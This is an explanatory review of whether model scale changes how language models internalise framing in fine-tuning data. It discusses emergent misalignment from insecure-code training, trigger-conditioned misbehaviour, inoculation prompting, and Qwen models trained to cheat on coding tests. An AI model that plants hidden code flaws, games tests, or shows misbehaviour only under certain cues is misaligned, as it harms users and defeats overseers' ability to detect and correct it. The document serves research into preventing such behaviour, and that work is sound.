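# How model scale affects whether framing in fine-tuning data is internalised

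## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large general collection. The developer supplies a smaller set of examples, often a few thousand prompts each paired with a desired response, and training adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. This usually also changes how the model responds to prompts unlike the examples. A model trained to answer arithmetic problems in Spanish, for instance, may well start answering questions about cooking in Spanish.

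Training examples often include framing, also called a training wrapper, which indicates how a reader should interpret the rest of the example. A piece of code may come with a note that a teacher needs it for a class, or a claim with the name of the newspaper that printed it. A human student who copies out insecure code for a lecture on security would take the framing into account and not conclude that insecure code is good practice. A language model may or may not do the same, and the question here is whether larger models do so more readily than smaller ones. Researchers usually test training methods on small models first, and the answer affects how far anyone can trust those tests, because a framing that works at 8 billion parameters might have a stronger or weaker effect at a hundred times that size.

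### Framing in the prompt and framing in the answer

The position of the framing determines how training acts on it. During fine-tuning the model goes through each example one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to whatever comes next. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next token falls, and training changes the model to shrink that penalty. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the loss with a separate weight for each side of the example:

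loss = −(1/N) × [ λ_p × Σ log P(prompt token | earlier prompt tokens) + λ_r × Σ log P(response token | whole prompt, earlier response tokens) ]

Here N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. Conventional fine-tuning sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1, so only the response contributes to the loss. Setting both to 1 restores the objective of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), λ_p is usually set to 0 because an assistant has to answer questions, and a loss on the prompt uses training signal to teach it to reproduce them. However, OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a default prompt weight of 0.01 until the company withdrew the setting in January 2024, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), and Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a low to moderate prompt weight rather than zero.

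The framing is still part of the model's input when the weight is zero, because the second sum conditions every response token on the whole prompt. If the prompt contains a request and a framing, training raises the probability of the response given both. No term in the loss is conditioned on the request alone, so how the model later responds to the request without the framing is a matter of generalisation, which the training data do not determine.

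Framing can also be part of the text that the model learns to produce. An answer might begin "Here is a deliberately vulnerable version for your students", and those words then count towards the loss like any others. Framing in whole documents normally counts too, because developers usually train on every token. The LessWrong post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* discusses documents in which one sentence declares a claim false and the claim itself follows. A model can learn both the claim and the habit of writing the disclaimer without connecting them.

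To study framing in the prompt alone, researchers therefore have to keep it out of the answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of confidently wrong trivia answers by discarding every response that came with a disclaimer or a hint that the error was intentional.

### Model size

Model size means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the total number of parameters exceeds the number active on any one token. Models can rank differently by total and active parameters, so anyone comparing models by size has to state which count they use.

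Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too, and those from different developers also differ in their training data and in the tuning they received before release. Comparing two models from one family, such as the Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B used in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), isolates size better than comparing a Llama model with a Gemma model, though not perfectly. Researchers have run many of the framing experiments on GPT-4.1, but OpenAI has not published its size, so those results can't be placed precisely by model size.

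### Three terms from neighbouring research

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment conditional if it appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data, and unconditional if it appears even without them.

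Out-of-context reasoning is the use of facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt, although *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reasoning whose steps are missing from the context window. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. A model trains on the statements that Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot and that Pangolin answers in German. It must then reply in German when a prompt mentions only Latent AI.

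Inoculation prompting modifies training prompts by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model will show the behaviour less once the instruction is removed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing each training pair (x, y) with (x′, y), where x′ is the modified prompt and the response y is unchanged. The model is then tested on prompts without the added instruction.

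### One flawed answer, four outcomes

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reprints a typical request from a public dataset of insecure code, for a user profile form with fields for a bio, a location and a website. Suppose the answer inserts whatever the visitor types straight into the web page, so an attacker could submit a script that runs in other people's browsers. Suppose also that three training sets contain this same answer, word for word, but differ in the user's message. In the first, the user makes only the request. In the second, the user adds that the flawed code is for a security class, much like the educational-purpose control in the original work on emergent misalignment. In the third, the user adds the order "do this whenever you can".

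A sensible reader would draw a different conclusion from each. Without framing, the assistant has added a flaw to a stranger's website without saying so. With the class framing, the assistant writes the flaw to help a teacher, which implies that it writes sound code for everyone else. The order implies that the assistant has a standing policy of planting flaws.

The model may learn none of this. Telling the four possible outcomes apart requires two test prompts: a neutral one, which is an ordinary question with no framing, and the same question with the framing attached. For the class framing, the question should be one where the framing doesn't justify a harmful answer, such as a request for advice about money, because a model that writes vulnerable code for a user who wants it is only complying. In the table, "plain rate" is the rate of harmful answers after training on the version without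 framing.

| Outcome | Class framing: neutral prompt | Class framing: framing repeated | Order: neutral prompt | Order: framing repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | plain rate | plain rate | plain rate | plain rate |
| Trigger | rare | common | rare | common |
| Mimicry | plain rate, with stray remarks about a class | plain rate, with more such remarks | plain rate, with stray echoes of the order | plain rate, with more such echoes |
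| Internalised | rare | rare | above plain rate | above plain rate |

When the model ignores the framing, it behaves as though the framing had never been in the data. The LessWrong post groups disclaimers, inoculation prompts and backdoor passwords together because each can fail in this way.

A trigger is a cue from training that switches on a learned behaviour that is otherwise rare. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* uses a nearly equivalent term, calling a trait "conditionalized" to a pattern if the pattern brings it out much more strongly than varied prompts without the pattern do. A model can easily learn wording as a cue when it is the same in every example. Inoculation experiments typically put one fixed sentence into every example, whereas Dubiński and colleagues point out that the educational control varies both the way the user asks and the purpose given.

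Mimicry is mainly a risk when the framing is in the response, because training then rewards the model for writing it. The model can learn to add phrases such as "for teaching purposes only" while still giving the same bad advice to everyone, and a tester who reads only a few outputs could easily mistake this for understanding. If the framing is in the prompt and prompt tokens have zero weight in the loss, the model isn't trained to write it.

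Framing is internalised when its implications shape a model's behaviour on prompts that don't contain the framing's words. This is close to out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use something that appeared only in its training data when it responds to a neutral prompt.

A neutral prompt can reveal more about the order framing than about the class framing. Under the class framing, harmful answers should be rare on a neutral prompt whether the model has internalised the framing or treats it as a trigger, so only the second prompt separates the two. Under the order, the neutral prompt can separate them, because a model that internalises "do this whenever you can" plants more flaws than one trained without framing, while a model that treats the order as a trigger plants fewer. Inoculation prompting aims for this decrease. Wichers and colleagues argue that if the instruction already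 brings out the behaviour, training does little to build it in. For the last column of the table, the original model must also be tested on the same prompt, since a model may obey a harmful order without any fine-tuning.

Real models will rarely match one row exactly. A model may partly internalise a framing and also react to its wording, and its rates will then lie between those in the table.

### Frame uptake

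Comparing models of different sizes takes a number that does not depend on how strongly each one learned the behaviour in the first place. Frame uptake, U, is the share of a trained-in behaviour that framing removes when the test prompts are neutral:

U = 1 − (T_framed − T_0) / (T_plain − T_0)

Each T is the rate of the behaviour on neutral prompts: T_framed after training with the framing, T_plain after training on the same examples without it, and T_0 before either. U is 0 if the framing changes nothing and 1 if it keeps the behaviour at its rate before training. U is negative if the framing makes the behaviour more common, as the internalised order would, and above 1 if the behaviour becomes less common than it was before training.

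An invented example shows why the ratio matters. Two models both have a T_0 of 0. Plain training on flawed code takes the small model to 10% harmful answers and the large model to 40%. Training with the class framing takes them to 6% and 24%. U is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 for the small model and 1 − 24/40 = 0.4 for the large one, so the framing removed the same fraction of the effect in both. A chart of the raw rates would make framing look four times as effective at the larger size, because the gap is 16 percentage points instead of 4. The gap is larger because the large model generalised more from the content of the examples. Any correlation between model size and misalignment after the same harmful fine-tuning therefore describes T_plain and does not determine U.

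The measure has weaknesses, and most of them affect small models more. If both models had given harmful answers 2% of the time before training, the same four trained rates would give a U of 0.5 for the small model and about 0.42 for the large one. If plain training barely teaches the behaviour, the denominator approaches zero and U becomes meaningless.

U is also subject to sampling error. Dubiński and colleagues draw 100 answers to each of eight questions. With 800 answers per condition, and treating the answers as independent, the small model's U of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the large model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* uses five answers per question, 40 in all. In a sample of that size, the small model's rates of 10% and 6% would mean four harmful answers in one condition and two or three in the other. Differences between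 training runs widen all these intervals.

It is also reasonable to compare rates in log-odds, a common alternative to a ratio. On that scale, the framing moves the large model somewhat further than the small one (0.75 against 0.55), so U is best read next to the raw rates.

A high U also does not show how the framing worked. The model would misbehave at the same low rate under neutral prompts whether it understood the point about the security class or merely tied its bad behaviour to the words "security class". *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that even an arbitrary fixed sentence can suppress a learned trait if it is present in training and absent at test. Training may also have failed to teach the behaviour under the framed prompts, which would push U towards 1 as well. An experimenter can start to separate these cases by restoring the framing at test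 time, both around the original task and around unrelated questions.

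## Theoretical reasons for scale to matter, in either direction

There is no settled theory of how frame uptake should change with model size. There are several accounts of what fine-tuning does, but most were written to explain something else. Each yields a prediction about size only with an added assumption about what larger models do differently, and changing that assumption can reverse the prediction.

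### A smaller update

An appendix to the inoculation paper by Wichers and colleagues sets out the one account with equations. T(M, C) is the extent to which model M shows a trait T in context C. The neutral context is C_0, and C_s is the same task with an instruction s added. M_0 is the model before fine-tuning, M_s is the model after fine-tuning under the instruction, and T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward. The appendix assumes that training continues until the model matches the data in the context it trained in, so T(M_s, C_s) = T*. It then defines

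k = [T(M_s, C_0) − T(M_0, C_0)] / [T(M_s, C_s) − T(M_0, C_s)]

The numerator is the change that training causes under neutral prompts, and the denominator is the change under instructed prompts. If k is 1, the whole change carries over to neutral prompts, and if k is 0, none of it does. Rearranging gives the neutral rate after training:

T(M_s, C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k × [T* − T(M_0, C_s)]

The bracketed term is how much training still has to add after the instruction has had its effect. Suppose two models both start at 0.05 on neutral prompts, training pushes the trait to 0.90, and k is 1. If the instruction alone raises the trait to 0.80 in the large model, training adds only 0.10 and the neutral rate ends at 0.15. If the instruction raises it to only 0.30 in the small model, training adds 0.60 and the neutral rate ends at 0.65.

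Plain training would take both models to 0.90 on neutral prompts, so frame uptake is

U = 1 − k × [T* − T(M_0, C_s)] / [T* − T(M_0, C_0)]

This is 0.88 for the large model and 0.29 for the small one. When k is 1, U is the share of the increase from 0.05 to 0.90 that the instruction produces before any training.

The argument assumes that an instruction brings out the behaviour more strongly in a larger model. That may hold for harmless traits, but a model with more safety training may refuse to show harmful ones. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful advice, possibly because the untuned model rejected the request. If refusals limited a large model's rate of the behaviour to 0.10 under the instruction, its neutral rate would end at 0.85 and its uptake would be 0.06.

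In the forum discussion of their work, Wichers and colleagues say that general instructions, such as one to obtain reward by any means, worked less well than specific ones. They guess that current models aren't smart enough, and don't know enough about the training data, to work out what a general instruction calls for. If so, model size should matter more when the framing doesn't state the behaviour.

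The other premise is that k stays the same across sizes. To check whether k is roughly constant, Wichers and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write answers with two traits, such as playful and brief. They then fine-tuned the same model on those answers with a prompt that asked for only one of the two, and rated eight traits with and without the request. This gave 32 estimates of k, nearly all close to 1 and slightly lower where the effect was large. The test covers one model and mild traits, so it can't show whether k changes with size.

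Their own results also include a case that the equations fit only if k is below 1. No instruction they tried made the base version of Qwen 2 7B cheat on coding tests before training. When the instruction elicits nothing, the formula reduces to U = 1 − k, so uptake should have been zero if k were 1. Yet training under those instructions still reduced cheating, while unrelated instructions were much less effective. Some of the cheating must therefore have remained conditional on the instruction.

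The results change if k falls with model size, as these invented cases show. Each starts at 0.05 on neutral prompts and is trained to 0.90.

| Invented model | Rate under the instruction before training | k | Neutral rate after training | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.30 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Large, follows the instruction better | 0.80 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Large, follows it better and k falls | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
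| Large, follows it no better but k falls | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Large, refuses | 0.10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

A large model can reach an uptake above 0.8 either because the instruction left little to learn, or because the model learned a great deal but shows it only when the instruction is present. Measuring all four rates in the definition of k distinguishes these cases, although the estimate is least precise where the instruction works best. With 800 independent answers per condition, k would be 1 give or take about 0.45 in the second row, and 0.25 give or take about 0.05 in the fourth. A low k also has a drawback that developers would notice, because the skills they wanted to teach may also appear only when the instruction is present.

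The equations describe one trait at a time, which suits an instruction that asks for the behaviour being tested. The security-class framing asks for flawed code, but the concern is harmful advice about money, which the framing would not elicit from either model. The argument covers that case only if a smaller update towards flawed code also means a smaller update towards harmfulness in general.

### Window shifting

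The equation does not require the instruction to request the behaviour. Window shifting is the more general hypothesis that the update depends on the gap between what the training prompt elicits before fine-tuning and what the training answers show. If the prompt elicits more of a behaviour than the answers show, fine-tuning should make the behaviour rarer. If it elicits less than the answers show, fine-tuning should make the behaviour more common than plain training would. In the strict form of the hypothesis, behaviour shifts by the same amount under every prompt, which corresponds to k = 1.

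Suppose a small model and a large one both flatter users 40% of the time under neutral framing, and both are trained on answers that flatter 90% of the time, with a framing that forbids flattery. Before training, the prohibition lowers the small model's rate to 30% and the large model's to 5%. Adding the gap between each of these rates and 90% to the neutral rate gives 100% for the small model and an impossible 125% for the large one. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that k depends on the scale used to measure the trait, and in log-odds the results are 93% and 99%. Plain training would give 90%, so uptake is −0.07 for the small model and −0.18 for the large one. Better instruction-following therefore moves uptake further above zero when the framing requests the behaviour and further below zero when the framing forbids it.

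The weak point in this argument is that a model can also close the gap by learning to disregard the instruction. In the forum thread on Wichers and colleagues' work, one commenter divides the training pressure from a mismatched example into three parts: one towards the demonstrated behaviour in general, one towards that behaviour under this particular instruction, and one towards ignoring instructions. Only the first part shifts neutral behaviour much. Nobody knows how the split varies with size, and a large model that follows the prohibition closely would close the largest gap by learning to ignore it.

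### Role inference

The arguments so far treat framing as something that raises or lowers a rate, but framing may also be evidence about who is speaking. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises the Persona Selection Model, which holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many characters in its data, and that a fine-tuned model's tendencies come largely from the character that later training brings out. On this view, insecure code points to a malicious or careless character unless the framing explains it, as the security-class framing does.

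Extending this explanation to model size is conjecture. The idea is that a larger model more readily detects that the examples contradict its earlier safety training, treats the contradiction as deliberate, and adopts a role that would explain it. If so, a framing that gives an innocent explanation should help a larger model more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant plants a flaw in half its answers and a helpful one does so in 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Each unframed example then favours the malicious role by 50 to 1. If the model takes the class framing fully into account, it assigns the helpful assistant the same 50% rate, and the examples favour neither role. If the model takes the framing only partly into account and puts the helpful assistant's rate at 25%, each example still favours the malicious role by 2 to 1, and ten examples together favour it by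 about 1,000 to 1. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but if training resembles it at all, a partial reading of the framing gives little protection over thousands of examples. Uptake of the framing would then stay low through the smaller model sizes and climb steeply after that.

A larger model might also be more likely to treat the framing as a pretext. Thousands of users who all happen to teach the same class could look suspicious, and the innocent explanation would have no benefit if the model picked up on this. The argument that scale helps therefore depends on the unstated premise that better inference about the speaker leads to the conclusion the developer intended.

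There is decent evidence that the roles exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the internal activity of an untuned model and reports that blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The first training step already reflected the data's apparent intent. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, a change of role explains only part of the misalignment.

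There is less evidence on model size, and it leans the other way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or flattery in one domain, then compared how often the behaviour appeared in that domain and in others. After a standard rescaling, the points for all five models fell close to a single line for each pair of domains. If larger models inferred a general role more readily, the behaviour should have spread more to other domains in the 14B model for the same amount of learning in the original domain. This is only weak evidence against a size effect, because the sizes differ by a factor of two, one 7B model departed clearly from the line in one pair, and none of the training data varied the framing.

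Role inference and the smaller-update argument make the same prediction for the class framing but not for the instruction "do this whenever you can". With that instruction, the smaller-update argument predicts fewer flaws on neutral prompts than after plain training, while role inference predicts more.

### Conditioning

A larger model might also learn the more exact rule of misbehaving only when the framing is present. That rule fits the training data perfectly, and it turns the framing into a trigger. Uptake of the framing would then rise with model size, even though the model had absorbed nothing of what the framing implies.

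The broader rule, "always misbehave", fits the data equally well, so a model will learn the narrow rule only if something other than the loss favours it. Dubiński and colleagues cite work showing that broad and narrow misalignment have separate representations inside a model, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. For scale to help, larger models would have to depart from that default more often, and greater capacity alone doesn't explain why they would.

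Small models don't seem to lack the capacity to tie a behaviour to a particular system prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding tests under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. They then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when no system prompt was present. Cheating rose slightly under the training prompt, to 74.2%, and fell to 10.7% under others. A 4-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to make its cheating depend on the prompt when training includes such a penalty.

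Zhao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary fine-tuning sometimes stays narrow, which amounts to a theory of k. They propose that all contexts share a default persona, the assistant that appears unless a system prompt specifies another. On this account, training in a context close to the default changes the shared persona, so the behaviour spreads to other contexts, and training in a distant context has a more local effect. They measured distance by comparing the model's internal activity under each system prompt with its activity under the default, and narrowness as the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, learning tended to be narrower when the distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

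They then changed the distance. They first trained the model to give its default answers on unrelated web text under a "playful mentor" prompt. When they later trained it to cheat under that prompt, the cheating spread almost completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1.

On this account, k falls with size if larger models represent a given framing as further from their default persona. That is plausible for a vivid role or an unusual order, but less so for a request that mentions a security class, because an ordinary assistant would handle such a request in its default persona. Comparing two models from different families can't establish a trend with size. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether the relationship holds for context in a user's message or in a document.

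Conditioning and a smaller update can also occur together. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, attribute the effect to reduced training pressure, but add that the model may show the trait only when a contextual trigger is present. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this at two sizes of Qwen2.5, where the right prompts could still elicit the suppressed behaviour.

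### Shallow change

If fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that a model already has, uptake of a framing should depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argue that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, using models small enough for their internal mechanisms to be studied. They use "wrapper" for the thin transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability, which is different from a training wrapper, the text that frames an example.

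In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a small transformer to count letters in a string. The target letter was *a* in 99.9% of the pretraining examples and *b* in 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* on strings where *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model mostly counted *a* and added one, which gave the right answer on these strings. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count *a*. The model learned to count *b* properly when *b* had been the target in 10% or 30% of pretraining examples and some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

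For framing, the shortcut would be to tie the behaviour to the framing's words, and the proper skill would be to work out what the framing implies. A larger model usually learns more of the rarer skills in the same pretraining data, so extra size might act like extra practice at counting *b*. Uptake would then rise with size through real internalisation. This also requires fine-tuning examples where the shortcut fails. In the experiment, when every string fitted the pattern, the shortcut worked perfectly and fine-tuning did not push the model away from it, and a dataset with the same framing in every example has the same problem.

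If the change is shallow, the effects of framing could also be easy to undo. Jain and colleagues trained small story-writing models to stop including plot twists. In one version, twists appeared in 44% of stories after this training and in 81% after 30 steps of retraining. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% after 30 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%.

Later work supports a qualified version of the claim. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dominant view that supervised fine-tuning mainly elicits abilities from pretraining, and *TuCo* (2025) introduces a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses in models with billions of parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For the pretrained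 SmolLM3 3B, scores on school mathematics kept improving until the adaptation reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model less deeply if it has already been instruction-tuned, whatever its size.

Which layers are trained also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less to other domains when they updated only the last three layers instead of the first three, although flattery spread equally in both cases. If researchers compare models of different sizes but also change which layers they train, they could therefore mistake an effect of layer location for an effect of size.

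### Predictions

Several of these accounts predict that uptake rises with size under the class framing, so finding such a rise would do little to show which is correct. Their predictions differ when the experimenter changes what the framing means or also measures the untuned model.

| Account | Hidden premise | Frame uptake as size grows | Observation that would separate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
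| Smaller update | Instructions elicit the behaviour more strongly in larger models, and k stays constant | Rises, or falls if larger models refuse more | Size stops mattering among models in which the instruction elicits the behaviour equally before training |
| Window shifting | Larger models follow instructions more closely in both directions | Moves further from zero, upwards or downwards | Framing that forbids the behaviour makes it more common on neutral prompts, increasingly so with size |
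| Role inference | Larger models judge the speaker better and take the framing at face value | Rises for the class framing, falls below zero for the standing order | The two framings have opposite effects on neutral prompts, though both elicit flawed code |
| Conditioning | Larger models prefer the narrower rule | Rises towards 1 for any consistent framing | An arbitrary fixed sentence works about as well, and k falls with size |
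| Shallow change | Larger models bring more of the relevant skill from pretraining | Rises if the skill was missing in smaller models, otherwise stays flat | Uptake follows the untuned model's ability to say what the framing implies, and brief retraining undoes it |

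## How models of different sizes respond to framing in the prompt

Most of the accounts above assume that larger models make more use of framing they can see. Researchers can check this without fine-tuning by changing the words around a question and comparing the answers of models of several sizes. Three studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. Larger models respond less to the surrounding words on some measures and far more on others.

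### Meaningful and meaningless context

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The effect of a context on token t is

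Δ_t = logit(t | context) − logit(t | no context)

For the query "The capital of Germany is", the right answer is Berlin, and each context introduces a competing word. Kukreja and colleagues used about 4.3 million prompts covering 47 kinds of fact to test seven Cerebras-GPT models and six Pythia models, all of them plain pretrained models. They fitted a power law, E(N) = a × N^b, where N is the number of parameters and E is the Δ of the competing word. If b is negative, the competing word has less influence as models grow.

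| Context before the query | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia | Δ at 111M (Cerebras-GPT) | Δ at 13B (Cerebras-GPT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.258 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.135 | −0.089 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.091 | +0.078 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random: "Telescope." | +0.217 | +0.156 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

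In Cerebras-GPT, doubling the number of parameters cuts the pull of a false statement by about 20% and raises the pull of a random word by about 16%. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger tendency both to copy whatever is in the prompt and to filter out what conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word does not conflict with stored knowledge, so only the copying affects it. The researchers did not look inside the models, so this explanation is a guess.

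The raw logits complicate both trends. About a third of the fall for false statements arises because larger models already give the false answer a higher score without context (6.19 at 13B against 3.65 at 111M), so the context adds less. Larger models also don't make more mistakes after a random word. The word reduces the right answer's lead by more in larger models, but that lead starts much bigger, so the average lead that remains still grows from 5.54 logits at 111M to 8.24 at 13B. After a false statement, the higher-scoring answer does change with size. The smallest model puts Munich ahead of Berlin by 5.53 logits on average, while the largest puts Berlin ahead by 1.03.

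### Phrases that say how to take a claim

Framing tells the reader what to do with content, such as a false statement. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) came closer to testing framing. It gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded whether each model favoured the city in the prompt or the one it had memorised. It then replaced the question with a plain unfinished sentence ("The capital of Poland is"), a possessive version, or a version that opened with "I learned that" or "Of course". The swing is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of memorised answers across the five wordings.

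In Pythia, the swing grew from 22.6 percentage points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 at 12 billion. No other family shows the same steady growth. The GPT-2 models, which go up to 1.5 billion parameters, had swings of only 6.6 to 16.4 points. The pretrained Qwen3 models had swings of 83.3 points at 1.7B and 91.5 at 8B, but 71.5 at 14B. After post-training, the Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B all had swings between 92.7 and 95.0 points, which leaves almost no room for growth. Among the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, the smallest, 3B, had the largest swing, at 67.4 points.

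Framing in the prompt affects a 1.7B Qwen3 model nearly as much as it affects a 12B Pythia model. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen3 reportedly on 36 trillion, so the amount of training may matter as much as the number of parameters.

It is also unclear how much of the swing is a response to framing, since some of it comes from switching between a question and an unfinished sentence. "Of course" might reasonably suggest common knowledge, and "I learned that" might refer to the sentence just read, but neither phrase changes what Poland's capital is. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer 0% of the time in the question format and 95% of the time after "Of course", which looks more like instability than good interpretation of the prompt.

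Fouilhé and colleagues also ran a test, on Pythia only, where the right response is clear. They changed "is London" to "is not London" in the opening statement. The last column below gives the share of in-prompt answers that adding "not" removed. Frame uptake is a similar measure for behaviour after training.

| Pythia size | Favours London after "is London" | Favours London after "is not London" | Share removed |
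| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M | 96% | 97% | −1% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 9% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 19% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 43% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 69% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 57% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 82% |

The smallest model behaves as though the "not" were missing. Part of the rise probably reflects knowledge, because a model that has never learned about Warsaw can't give it as the answer instead of London. But Pythia models from 1.4B upwards recall at least 85% of capitals when nothing contradicts them, and the share removed still rises from 43% to 82% over that range, with a dip at 6.9B. The effect also weakens with 128 tokens of true statements about other capitals in between, when "not" lowers the 12B model's rate by only 12 points, from 31% to 19%.

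### Questions that lean towards an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models within a family are more robust to framing, using nine models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and questions on law, finance and medicine. In a typical item, the model has to classify the legal problem in a post by someone who wants to sue a chain store whose local branch has closed. The neutral question lists four categories, while a framed question names one of them, such as "Is this a consumer question?" when the right category is courts.

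The table shows average multiple-choice accuracy when the framing comes only from the question's wording. It also shows a strict score, which requires the model to answer every misleading variant of a case correctly.

| Model | Right option named | Wrong option named | Gap in points | Strict score, multiple choice | Strict score, yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 | 17.6% | 11.4% |
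| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 | 23.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 51.5% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 | 18.6% | 38.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 | 47.3% | 15.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 46.6% | 12.0% |

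On multiple-choice questions, the wording affects larger models less in all four families. Their scores fall less when the question points to a wrong option and rise less when it points to the right one. Kim and colleagues report a similar but weaker trend for yes/no questions, though the strict scores on those questions fall with size in every family except Gemma. A tendency to answer "yes" may have inflated the small models' scores. In 30.8% of cases, Mistral 7B got every question with the answer "yes" right, but it never got every question with the answer "no" right.

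Kim and colleagues also conclude that models answer accurately when the prompt gives a misleading reason but the question itself is not misleading. This would be useful to know for training wrappers, which often state a reason. However, the questions in their templates for this condition still name the right option, which may explain the high accuracy.

### Why the measures disagree

These tests differ mainly in how a competent reader should respond to the framing. When the facts of a legal case are in the prompt, a question's mention of consumer law adds no evidence and the model should ignore it, whereas the word "not" reverses a statement's meaning and should affect the response. Larger models mostly do better on both tests, so they tend to be less sensitive to the mention of consumer law and more sensitive to "not". The weaker influence of false statements in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia also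 fits this pattern. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. It tested 18 models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on false claims expressed in 19 ways, and the larger models tended to accept fewer of them. Across all models, "Remember that London is the capital of France" was unusually persuasive and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was unusually unpersuasive.

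Better reading explains only some of the effects of scale. Random words also influence larger models more, which has nothing to do with meaning, and a larger model can read a cue correctly and then rely on it too much. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes agents that work from stored notes, some of them out of date. The larger models read the notes' timestamps correctly and relied more on a stale note as a result. Labelling the up-to-date information as the current context cut that reliance to zero in an 8B model but had little effect on the smaller ones.

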